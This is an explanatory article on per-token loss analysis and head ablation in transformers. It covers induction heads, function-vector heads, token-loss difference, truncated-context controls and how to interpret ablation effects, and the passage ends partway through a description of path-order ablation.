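# Per-token loss analysis: tracing in-context learning to parts of a language model

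## What are per-token loss, in-context learning and model components?

Per-token loss analysis is a family of methods for studying how a language model uses earlier text to predict the next word. Predictions late in a text are usually better than early ones because the model has more context. An analyst records the model's prediction error, or loss, at every position, then switches off one part of the network and runs the same texts again. If the late predictions get worse while the early ones stay about as good, that part probably contributed to the improvement. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used the name for one of these methods, which compares models by their losses on a fixed set of 10,000 tokens. The same paper argued that most of the improvement might come from one kind of component, the induction head, and much of the later work tests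 that claim.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Tokens are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are roughly words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words. In a toy version of their running example, a model with a vocabulary of four words is given "so long and thanks for" and assigns the next word a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

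Suppose the text goes on with "all". The per-token loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

loss = −ln p(the token that came next)

Here the loss is 0.82. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. A probability of 1 for the right token gives zero, and a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token.

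Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A fall of one nat means the right token became about 2.7 times as probable, whether it started at 0.3 or at 0.003. Even an average fall of 0.1 nats over many tokens means the geometric mean of the right token's probability rose by about 11%.

The model always gets the true text as its context, even where it would have predicted something else, so an early mistake does not affect later measurements. One pass over a text gives a loss at every position. Training normally averages these losses, as the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* explains, and adjusts the model to lower the average. Per-token analysis keeps the losses separate because the average does not show where in the text the model did well.

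### The parts of a transformer

The models in this research are transformers, the standard design for large language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the *residual stream* at that position. The stream is a running total: each later part of the network reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Jurafsky and Martin put the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more, and each layer contains a set of *attention heads* and one *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feedforward layer). Leaving aside some rescaling, the bookkeeping for a layer is

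stream after = stream before + outputs of all the heads + output of the MLP

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs are added together. The usual way of writing the equations hides this. It makes sense to remove a single head because each head adds its own distinct vector to the stream.

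An MLP works only on the stream at one position, while attention heads can bring in information from other positions. So whatever a model gains from its context must pass through attention heads, which is a good reason why researchers who study that gain mostly remove heads. MLPs may still do much of the processing of the information that heads bring in.

After the last layer, a final normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. A matrix called the unembedding then converts the result into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

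At each position, an attention head computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, and a softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

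An attention head performs two separate operations. Queries and keys (the "QK circuit") determine where the head attends, while values and the output matrix (the "OV circuit") determine what it writes once it attends there. In single-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that a head that helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and what it writes depends only on "keep", so it has to make both "mind" and "bay" more likely in both places. Because the two operations are separate, an experimenter can also record the attention patterns in one run and hold them fixed in another, so that only what the heads write can change.

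### Induction heads and function-vector heads

An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the context. If a token [B] came right after a token [A] earlier, and [A] now appears again, the head raises the probability of [B]. The usual shorthand for this is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head makes "sat" more likely.

At the second "cat", the induction head has to attend to "sat", but nothing about the token "sat" connects it with cats. A second head in an earlier layer, the *previous-token head*, supplies the connection. At every position, it attends one step back and writes the previous token's identity into the current position's stream, so the stream at "sat" also carries the information "preceded by *cat*". The induction head's query at the second "cat" matches that information, so the head attends to "sat" and its OV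 circuit raises the logit of "sat". *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the same steps on the string "a b c a b" and notes that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean.

The circuit needs at least two layers because one head has to read what the other wrote. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows this on an artificial task that requires matching and copying, at which one-layer models failed. In a two-layer model, no head scored noticeably as a previous-token head or an induction head at training step 120. By step 200, as the loss dropped, previous-token heads had formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second.

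Such a circuit is hard to identify from the weights of a large model, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one ("prefix matching"), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to ("copying"). Using random tokens excludes heads that merely rely on which words tend to occur together. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measure prefix matching by repeating a string of 50 random tokens and averaging the attention from each token in the second copy to the token after its first occurrence. This prefix-matching score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the usual way to identify induction heads.

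The score measures only where the head attends. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that strengthened them, found that a probe using attention alone did worse than one that also used what the head writes. A high score therefore makes a head a good candidate, but we still need to check that it copies.

Literal repetition is a fairly small part of ordinary prose, so induction heads can explain most of the gain from context only if they also do something looser. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads also complete [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where the starred tokens are only similar to the others, such as the same words in another language. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives some theoretical support for a version of this. It proves that a two-layer induction circuit can combine evidence from partial matches of the context,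 whereas the textbook description requires an exact match. It is less clear how far this applies to large models, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the mechanism there as more complex.

A *function-vector head* carries information about a task, whereas an induction head carries a token to copy. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a task, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they made the function vector by summing the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect. Adding this vector to the residual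 stream of a prompt without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only queries that the model answered correctly when given examples.

This category is less clear-cut than it sounds. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some heads that respond to the task work against the correct answer, and *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds another, largely separate set of heads that also represent the task.

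### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two different things, and the model components they attribute it to depend heavily on which meaning they use. In both cases, the model's weights, which are the numbers learned during training, don't change.

In-context learning can mean that loss falls at later positions in a text. Olsson and colleagues use this meaning, which they trace to 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues. The term can also mean that a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, which is often called few-shot learning and became famous with GPT-3. For example, given "hello → bonjour, thank you → merci, goodbye →", the model should produce the French for "goodbye". Few-shot accuracy is the share of such queries that the model answers correctly.

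Falling loss is a much broader notion than few-shot learning. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose that some kind of in-context learning occurs wherever the best predictor with access to the whole history beats the best predictor that has only the current item and its position. This includes few-shot tasks, instructions, role play, and working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". They treat few-shot learning as a relatively narrow subset in which the context consists of parallel pairs.

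Per-token loss directly measures the broad notion of in-context learning, so nobody has to choose a list of tasks. However, Olsson and colleagues concede that this definition "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest". A drop in average loss on ordinary text might come from repeated names, a settled topic, or something that deserves to be called learning a task, and researchers cannot tell which from the average alone.

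Even when the loss is computed on the answer token of a few-shot prompt, it can fall without accuracy improving. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.05 to 0.3, the loss falls by 1.8 nats, but the model's top choice is still wrong if some wrong answer has a probability of 0.4. Yin and Steinhardt therefore recommend calling the gap between the loss at an early position and the loss at a late one *token-loss difference*, and keeping "in-context learning" for few-shot performance.

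The word "learning" can also mislead, because neither measure shows whether a model is acquiring an ability from the context or locating one it already had. Olsson and colleagues remark in a note that either is possible, and loss could fall in both cases.

### The attribution question

Each head's share of the improvement can't be read off from what it adds to the residual stream, even though the stream is a sum, because the total then passes through a normalisation and a softmax. The normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the whole total, so removing one head rescales the contribution of every other. The softmax makes the effect of a logit change on the loss depend on the prediction before the change. If a head raises the logit of the right token by 1 and changes nothing else, the loss falls by 0.92 nats when the token's probability was 0.05, by 0.38 when it was 0.5, and by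 0.03 when it was 0.95.

Heads also depend on each other. The induction head has nothing to match without the previous-token head, so removing either head eliminates the same improvement in loss. Attributing the full improvement to each head would count it twice.

Researchers want to know which components produce the fall in loss at later positions, and how much each one contributes. To find out, they use ablation, in which they replace a component's output and measure the loss again. The results take some care to interpret.

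## How is improvement with more context measured?

Before researchers can attribute an improvement to part of a model, they need to measure it. They usually average the per-token losses at each position over many texts, then compare an early position with a late one. The difference is easy to compute, but a large difference doesn't always mean that the model used its context well.

### The position loss curve

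To compute a position loss curve, an analyst collects many texts of the same length, runs the model over each one, and stores the loss at every position. The curve's value at position t is the average over all the texts:

L(t) = average of −ln p(token t, given tokens 1 to t − 1)

Olsson and colleagues used 10,000 texts of 512 tokens, so their curve has 512 points, each the average of 10,000 losses. They used the same texts for every model and training checkpoint, so any difference between two curves comes from the models.

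They took the technique from earlier work on how loss depends on scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, split the loss by position in a 1,024-token context and found that, for a model of a given size, it falls roughly as a power law. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), describes the trend as a power law plus a constant:

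L(t) ≈ c + a · t^(−α)

Here c is the floor, the loss that remains however long the context is, a sets the size of the improvement, and α sets how fast it comes. Each doubling of the context removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor, whether from 10 tokens to 20 or from 250 to 500. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) fitted an exponent of 0.325 on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and 0.265 on Wikipedia articles, so each doubling removes about 20% of the loss above the floor on TinyStories and 17% on Wikipedia. They fitted only the short-context end of the curve, and it isn't clear that the same exponents hold over thousands of tokens.

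Kaplan and colleagues left open whether the power law comes from correlations in language or from the way transformers learn. Newer results suggest that it comes from language. Cagnetta and colleagues compared several kinds of transformer with Mamba, a design without attention heads, and with infini-gram, which counts phrases in a corpus. As the training data grew, all of them approached the same curve. Models with very different components can therefore have the same position loss curve, so the curve shows how much improvement there is to attribute but little about the mechanism behind it.

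In the 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues also trained models that never saw more than eight tokens at a time. On the earliest tokens, even modestly sized models of this kind had lower loss than the largest models with 1,024-token contexts, although both had the same few tokens to predict from. The paper's explanation is that the 8-token models could devote all their capacity to those positions. The first eight positions make up less than 1% of the training loss of a 1,024-token model, so doing worse there barely raises its average loss. Early loss therefore depends partly on how much those positions counted in training, and so does any measure that subtracts late loss from early loss.

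### The token-loss difference

The most common summary of the curve uses just two of its points:

token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

A positive value means that the model predicts the 500th token better than the 50th. Papers differ on the sign. Olsson and colleagues first define their "in-context learning score" with the opposite sign, as the loss at position 500 minus the loss at position 50, but a few pages later describe it as the loss at position 50 minus the loss at position 500. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the first definition, so a drop in its score means that the model has improved.

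Olsson and colleagues call their choice of positions somewhat arbitrary. Position 500 is near the end of a 512-token text. By position 50 the model has seen enough to identify basic properties such as the language and type of document, but most of the text is still to come. Starting there leaves out the steep fall in loss over the first few dozen tokens, much of which probably comes from working out what kind of text this is.

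The average loss at a single position is noisy. Suppose the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats. With 10,000 texts, each point on the curve has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and the difference between two points has a standard error of about 0.04. With the 100,000 texts that Hoogland and colleagues used, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.013. Comparisons between two models on the same texts are more precise than this, because a token that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

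Averaging over a window of neighbouring positions also reduces the noise. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) groups positions into windows that double in width: 1–2, 3–4, 5–8, 9–16 and so on. This suits a curve that changes quickly at first and slowly later. The paper's averages over the whole context still weight every position equally. If they weighted every window equally, the first two positions would count as much as the last thousand.

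An analyst who wants to know where along the context the improvement happens can use the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of position:

dL / d ln t ≈ (L(t₂) − L(t₁)) / (ln t₂ − ln t₁)

Because the derivative is taken with respect to ln t, it gives the change in loss for a given percentage increase in context. For example, a fall of 0.4 nats between positions 50 and 500 is 0.17 nats per unit of ln t, or 0.12 nats per doubling. Olsson and colleagues plotted this derivative at every position and training checkpoint to check that the sudden rise of the token-loss difference early in training didn't depend on their choice of positions. Before the rise, the loss largely stopped improving at around token 50, but afterwards it kept falling well past that point.

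### Why small and large models have the same difference

After that early rise, the token-loss difference stays at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training in nearly every model that Olsson and colleagues trained, from two layers up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Only one-layer models never reach that level. This is odd, since almost everything else about language models improves with size and more training.

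To test whether this result depended on the choice of positions 50 and 500, Olsson and colleagues fixed the late position at 8,192, the last token that their larger models could take in, and varied the early one. The amount of improvement still differed only slightly between models, and for some early positions the small models improved slightly more. They trained each model only once, so these slight differences may be due to chance.

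Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but most of the gap forms within the first ten tokens. After that the loss curves run roughly parallel, so the difference in loss between two later positions is about the same for large and small models. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues call the constant difference "strange" rather than "shocking".

The lower bound on loss helps to show what is constant here. With a given amount of context, no model can have an average loss below the conditional entropy H(t), the uncertainty that remains about the next token even for a perfect predictor. Every model's loss is this bound plus an excess E(t) that comes from the model's own errors. So

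L(50) − L(500) = [H(50) − H(500)] + [E(50) − E(500)]

The first bracket depends only on the texts, so it is the same for every model. If the total is also the same for every model, the second bracket must be too, so a larger model's errors shrink by about the same amount at position 50 as at position 500. The models could still use the context in different ways.

Equal drops in loss may not have the same cause in different models. Suppose a small model goes from a loss of 4.0 to 3.6, and a large one from 2.9 to 2.5. The typical probability of the right token rises by about half in both, from 1.8% to 2.7% in the small model and from 5.5% to 8.2% in the large one. But the large model has already made many of the easy gains, perhaps because it knows more about the world and can recognise a topic from a few words. To gain another 0.4 nats, it probably has to find clues in the context that the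 small model misses. Olsson and colleagues suggest this, and they apply the same reasoning to training. After the difference rises early in training, the loss at position 50 keeps falling, so the model may need new mechanisms to keep the difference at 0.4. This is a conjecture, but it weakens any argument that a constant difference implies a constant cause.

A lower loss is easy to confuse with a larger token-loss difference. In the example, the large model's loss is 1.1 nats lower than the small model's at both positions, yet its token-loss difference is no larger. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports two separate comparisons with a standard model of the same size: the model's loss at each position relative to the standard model's, and its early-to-late improvement minus the standard model's. A model can do worse on the first measure and better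 on the second, since a higher loss at position 50 can increase its token-loss difference.

### Does lower late loss mean that the model used its context?

The token-loss difference compares two different tokens, and the one at position 500 may be easier to predict than the one at position 50 regardless of context.

A model can have a positive token-loss difference without using distant text. If texts were uniform along their length, a model limited to the last ten tokens would have a flat loss curve from position 11 onwards. But real documents often begin with headlines, names and dates, which are hard to predict, and settle into more predictable prose later. The model's curve would then fall, making the difference positive. An ablation could mislead in the same way. Removing a head that helps predict some type of word common late in documents would reduce the difference, even if the head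 attends only one or two tokens back.

Differences in document length can also distort the comparison. If short documents drop out of the average at later positions, the loss at position 500 is averaged over a different set of texts than the loss at position 50. Using only texts long enough to include every position solves this, but the results then describe only long documents.

Images provide the clearest evidence that the loss at a position depends on more than the amount of context before it. Henighan and colleagues trained transformers to predict images one colour value at a time, row by row from the top left. Context grows steadily through the image, as it does in text, but the loss doesn't fall steadily. It is highest at the first pixels and near the centre. The centre is probably hard to predict because photographs tend to have their subject there and plain background at the edges.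 In the same study, the loss on video fell as a power law from frame to frame, with an oscillation caused by the way the videos were encoded. Henighan and colleagues conclude that how loss changes with position depends on the structure of the data.

Text is much more like video than like images in this respect. The fall in loss probably doesn't come entirely from easier words, but the curve can't show how much of it does.

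### Scoring the same token with less context

A better control keeps the token fixed and changes the context. The analyst picks a token, records its loss when the model has the full preceding text, then deletes everything except the last k tokens and runs the model again:

gain from distant text = loss with the last k tokens − loss with the full context

The control compares the loss on the same word in the same document with full and truncated context, so the word's difficulty cancels and the difference is the benefit of the deleted text. The control takes much more computation, which is probably why the position curve remains popular. One pass over a 512-token text gives all 512 points for the position curve, whereas the control needs a separate pass for nearly every truncated context.

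Shortening the text is also an imperfect control, because the result usually starts mid-sentence and the target moves to an earlier position in the model's input. Both changes could raise the loss a little in a model that rarely saw such fragments in training.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) applies this control to three long-context models, repeatedly doubling the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict when the context doubled, and this share was always larger than the share that became harder. The paper concludes that the fall in average loss comes from a large number of tokens. However, the count treats a gain of 0.001 nats the same as a gain of 3 nats, so a few tokens could still account for most of the fall.

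LongPPL, which Fang and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) only on tokens that become clearly easier to predict with more context. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes the procedure. A reference model first scores every token twice, once with the full context and once with only a local chunk. A token counts as a key token if the full context clearly lowers its loss and the resulting loss is reasonably low. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full context. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. The 2026 paper leaves out texts with fewer than ten key tokens because they gave unstable results, with occasional extreme values.

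This selection seems to matter in practice. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts predicts performance on short tasks well, but that three studies found perplexity on long texts did not track long-context comprehension. It reports that LongPPL does track it. A likely reason is that averaging over all tokens dilutes the effect of distant text. If 5% of tokens depend on distant text, and that text lowers the loss on each by 2 nats, the average loss falls by only 0.1 nats, which other differences between models can easily hide.

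LongPPL is limited by the reference model used to select key tokens. If that model can't detect that a word depends on distant text, LongPPL excludes the word, so a better model's score doesn't improve when it predicts the word well.

Truncation shows that distant text helped, but not which of its features helped. The model might be using a specific earlier passage or just the text's general vocabulary. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) separates the two by shuffling the context. In each document, the study scores a fixed target of 30 tokens at the midpoint with contexts of different lengths, first in the original order and then with the same context tokens in random order. The difference between the two results measures the benefit of word order. The study uses only documents of at least 1,104 tokens, so that every target has 1,024 tokens of context before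 it.

The study uses models only as tools for studying language, but its design would suit research on attention heads. An induction head needs token [B] to come right after token [A], and shuffling breaks up most such pairs while leaving the topic recognisable. Shuffling should do much less harm to a head that tracks only the topic. But scrambled text is unlike a model's normal training data, so part of the rise in loss could come from its unfamiliarity.

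### Differential loss

The position curve and the truncated-context control sometimes give the same answer. Cagnetta and colleagues set out when this happens, using a quantity that they call the *differential loss*. For a context of n tokens, it is the average change in a token's loss when the model gets one more token of earlier text:

Δ(n) = average of [loss given the previous n tokens − loss given the previous n − 1 tokens]

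Both losses are on the same token, so this is the truncated-context control with the smallest possible cut. A negative value means the extra context token helped.

They then assume *stationarity*: a stretch of text has the same statistics wherever in the window it falls. Under this assumption, the average loss given n − 1 previous tokens is the same for a token late in the window as for one early in it. The second term of Δ(n) then equals a point on the ordinary position curve. Since the token at position t has t − 1 tokens before it,

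Δ(n) = L(n + 1) − L(n)

Each step down the position curve is then exactly the benefit of one more token of context. Adding up the steps from position 50 to position 500 gives

L(50) − L(500) = −[Δ(50) + Δ(51) + … + Δ(499)]

If the texts are stationary, the difference in token loss fairly measures what the model gains from the extra 450 tokens, even though it compares losses on different words.

Text windows are stationary if every position contains the same mix of words, which depends on how the analyst cuts them. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that this assumption usually holds because training pipelines cut long texts at random places, so any given word is equally likely to land at position 50 or position 500. If every window starts at the beginning of a document, the assumption fails, and each step of the curve combines the benefit of context with the change from openings to later prose.

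To check this, an analyst can take some tokens from late in the window, cut their context to 49 tokens, and compare their average loss with L(50). If their loss is lower, the late tokens were easier to begin with, and the token-loss difference overstates the benefit of context by that amount.

### Two pairs of positions can disagree

Even with suitable texts, the difference in loss between two points doesn't reflect the rest of the curve. Hoogland and colleagues found a case where this matters in a small transformer of about 50,000 parameters, trained on an artificial regression task. Each prompt contains a series of examples, in which the input is a list of four numbers and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples. The loss is the squared error of the predicted output.

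Hoogland and colleagues computed one score from the losses on inputs 1 and 4, and another from those on inputs 4 and 8. Without noise, about four examples would be enough to determine four weights. The first score therefore roughly measures how well the model finds the rule, and the second how well it refines its estimate with more examples.

Early in the period when the model was acquiring this ability (about steps 1,000 to 40,000), the first score, the improvement from input 1 to input 4, grew, while the second, the improvement from input 4 to input 8, shrank. The second score levelled off around step 23,000, and the first kept improving throughout training. Hoogland and colleagues describe the model as temporarily getting worse on later inputs. The second score alone can't establish this, because it would also shrink if the model improved on both inputs but faster on input 4.

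This is a toy model with only eight examples in its context. Olsson and colleagues found that the choice of positions made little difference in their language models, but they were comparing whole models. A single head could easily help predictions in one part of the context and hurt them in another, and an ablation study that reported only L(50) − L(500) might show no effect. Plotting the ablation effect at every position would reveal the effect with almost no extra work, since the model has already produced all the losses.

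## How does removing a component show what it contributes?

If an attention head helps a model use its context, removing the head should make the model worse at predicting late tokens. Olsson and colleagues compare this kind of test to a knockout experiment in genetics, in which a biologist disables one gene and observes what changes in the organism. The experimenter removes the head only while the model is making predictions and does not retrain the model, so the other heads cannot learn to do what the removed head did, although some may already be able to.

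### The procedure

1. Fix a set of texts, all long enough to reach the last position of interest.
2. Run the intact model over the texts and store the loss at every position of every text.
3. Choose one head and replace its output with zeros at every position, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. Some researchers use an average output instead of zeros.
4. Run the same texts again and store the new losses.
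5. At each position of each text, subtract the intact model's loss from the new loss.
6. Average these differences over the texts. The average at position j is the ablation effect δ(j). A positive value means that the model predicts worse there without the head.
7. Restore the head and repeat steps 3 to 6 with the next one.
8. Compare the result with the effect of removing randomly chosen heads.

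Both runs cover the same tokens, so the difficulty of each token cancels in step 5. Suppose the change in loss from removing a head has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across individual tokens. With 10,000 texts, the ablation effect at one position then has a standard error of 0.005 nats, so small effects are detectable.

The comparison in step 8 matters because almost any damage to a trained network raises its loss. An analyst who removes every head in turn can compare each head with the others, but one who removes heads in groups also needs to test random groups of the same size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* removes up to 20% of a model's heads at once and compares the token-loss difference with its value after removing random sets, using sixteen sets for each size. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones would make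 the comparison even fairer, because removing a head in an early layer can disturb more of the later computation.

Some models in the same paper are "looped", meaning that they run the same block of layers more than once, so a single set of weights acts at two depths. The paper counts each use of a head as a separate head, because the head receives different input each time and may do something different with it. Researchers can then remove one use while leaving the other in place.

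### Why the token-loss difference can rise when a model gets worse

Removing a head turns L(50) into L(50) + δ(50), and L(500) into L(500) + δ(500). The token-loss difference S = L(50) − L(500) therefore becomes

S after removal = S + δ(50) − δ(500)

and so

change in S = δ(50) − δ(500)

S falls only if δ(500) is larger than δ(50), meaning the removal does more harm late in the text than early. Equal harm at both positions cancels out, however large.

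The numbers in this example are invented:

| | δ(50) | δ(500) | L(50) | L(500) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | – | – | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Without head A | 0.02 | 0.22 | 3.22 | 3.02 | 0.20 |
| Without head B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.50 | 3.10 | 0.40 |
| Without head C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 3.45 | 2.95 | 0.50 |

Head A behaves as we would expect if it used distant context. Removing it barely raises the loss at position 50 but raises it by 0.22 nats at position 500, and S halves.

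Removing head B raises the loss more than removing head A at both positions, yet S stays at 0.40. Head B may still use the context. A head that identifies the language of a text from its first 20 tokens, for example, would help about equally at positions 50 and 500, and S measures only how much the model improves between the two.

Without head C the model is worse at both positions, but S rises to 0.50 because the early loss rises more than the late loss. Cases like this seem to be common. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads increased the token-loss difference in their small attention-only models, which are transformers without MLPs. They admit that this seems "kind of crazy" at first, since damage appears to make a model better at learning from context. They explain that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language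 or from the context. For example, a head might help to complete "thank you very" with "much". Without that head, the model does worse the first time the phrase appears. After that, an induction head can copy "much" from the earlier occurrence, so removing the first head does less harm late in the text.

The procedure measures each head's marginal effect, which is the change in S when that head alone is removed. These changes can be written as percentages of the improvement, 50% for head A and −25% for head C, but they aren't shares of it, because the percentages for all the heads need not add up to 100%.

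A rise in S can also have more than one cause. If a head had effects of 0 at position 50 and −0.10 at position 500, removing it would also raise S to 0.50, but this time because late predictions had improved. Reporting δ(50) and δ(500) separately distinguishes the two cases. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* plots the effect at every position of a 4,096-token context, with 9% of the heads removed. The effect of removing function-vector heads largely levels off, much as it would for head B, while the effect of removing induction heads keeps growing with position, as it would for head A.

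### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

Removing a head also changes what later layers read from the residual stream, which can alter what later heads write and where they attend. Olsson and colleagues describe two versions of step 3 that treat this differently.

In a *full ablation*, the experimenter sets the head's output to zero and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Every later query, key and value can change, so every later attention pattern can change.

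A *pattern-preserving ablation* takes two passes over each text:

1. Run the intact model and save the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

In the second pass, later heads attend exactly where they did in the intact model. Their outputs may still change, because they compute their values from a residual stream that no longer contains the removed head's output.

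Full and pattern-preserving ablations can give very different results for a previous-token head. After a full ablation, the induction head that relies on it no longer attends to the right token to copy, and the loss on repeated phrases rises. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head uses its attention pattern from the first pass, so it copies the right token much as before and the previous-token head seems to contribute very little.

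Both results are correct. Full ablation measures everything that depends on a head, including the attention of later heads, so it attributes the same improvement to both heads in the pair. Pattern-preserving ablation attributes the improvement only to the head that finally moves the information, leaving out the earlier head that determines where that head attends. Olsson and colleagues use the pattern-preserving version for their main results and put the full ablations in an appendix, so a reader who saw only the main results could easily underestimate the contribution of previous-token heads.

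The choice of version makes no difference for a head in the last layer, because there are no later heads whose patterns could change. In the attention-only models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the induction heads form in the last layer, so their effects don't depend on the version, although the effects of earlier heads do.

Researchers can also run the reverse experiment, in which they change where a head attends and leave its other computations alone. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes one in a comment published with the Olsson paper. His group took two-layer attention-only models and replaced a head's attention scores with those of an idealised head that follows a simple rule. They then calculated how much of the ablation effect the idealised head recovered:

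share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the idealised head) / (loss without the head − loss of the intact model)

For the previous-token head, the rule "always attend one token back" recovered 99% of the head's effect. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to exact [A][B] … [A] matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Roughly a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore came from attention the rules did not capture. Ablation alone would have shown the size of the effect, but not how much of it the textbook description explains.

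### Do the effects of different heads add up?

If the effects of heads added up, an analyst could remove the heads one at a time and divide the improvement among them. The effects nearly add up in attention-only models with frozen attention patterns, because each head then only takes a weighted average of vectors and multiplies it by matrices, and both operations are linear.

Take a model with head 1 in the first layer and head 2 in the second. Leaving aside normalisation, its logits are a sum of four terms:

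logits = D + T₁ + T₂ + T₁₂

D is the *direct path*, which runs from the current token to the output without passing through any head. T₁ and T₂ are what heads 1 and 2 each contribute without the other. T₁₂ is information that head 1 writes into the stream and head 2 then reads and moves again.

A pattern-preserving ablation subtracts every term that involves the removed head:

- Removing head 1 subtracts T₁ + T₁₂.
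- Removing head 2 subtracts T₂ + T₁₂.
- Removing both subtracts T₁ + T₂ + T₁₂.

Adding the effects of the two separate removals counts the heads' shared term, T₁₂, twice. Otherwise the effects add up exactly. Two heads in the same layer have no shared term, because neither takes the other's output as input. On this basis, Olsson and colleagues call ablation with frozen patterns a principled way to measure what heads contribute in attention-only models.

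The procedure measures loss, though, and neither the final normalisation nor the step from logits to loss is linear.

An invented example shows how much the logarithm can matter. Suppose the intact model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 nats, and two heads each raise that token's logit by 2 while changing nothing else. Removing either head lowers the probability to 0.55 and raises the loss to 0.60, an effect of 0.49. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.14 and raises the loss to 1.96, an effect of 1.85. The separate effects add up to 0.99, a little more than half of the joint effect, even though the heads' contributions to the logits add exactly. This gap is much smaller for heads that change the logits very little.

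MLPs make even the logits non-additive. An MLP consists of many units called neurons, each of which combines its inputs and passes the total through a nonlinear function. For example, a simplified neuron might output max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b come from two heads. If both equal 1, the output is 1. Removing either head or both reduces the output to 0, so each head is credited with the whole output. Olsson and colleagues mention other complications from MLPs. An ablation may shift the typical input of some neurons and disrupt them, even if the head was doing nothing useful for the prediction. An MLP may also normally use two heads but work reasonably well with one, in which case removing either does little harm.

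In a model with MLPs, freezing the attention patterns doesn't make the effects of removing different heads additive, because the MLPs are nonlinear. The effect of removing one head is still real, but the sum of these effects over heads has no clear meaning. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat their ablations as only suggestive about the main source of the improvement in models with MLPs.

### Removing all the paths of one length

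*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also used frozen patterns, but to remove terms like T₁₂ and see whether they matter. No single component produces such a term, so Elhage and colleagues couldn't remove it by setting one output to zero. They grouped the terms by *order*, the number of heads that the information passes through, and removed a whole order at a time. D has order zero, T₁ and T₂ have order one, and T₁₂ has order two.

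Their method runs the model repeatedly and reuses outputs from earlier runs:

1. Run the model and save all the attention patterns. Every later run uses these patterns.
2. Run it again. Save the output of each head, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss.
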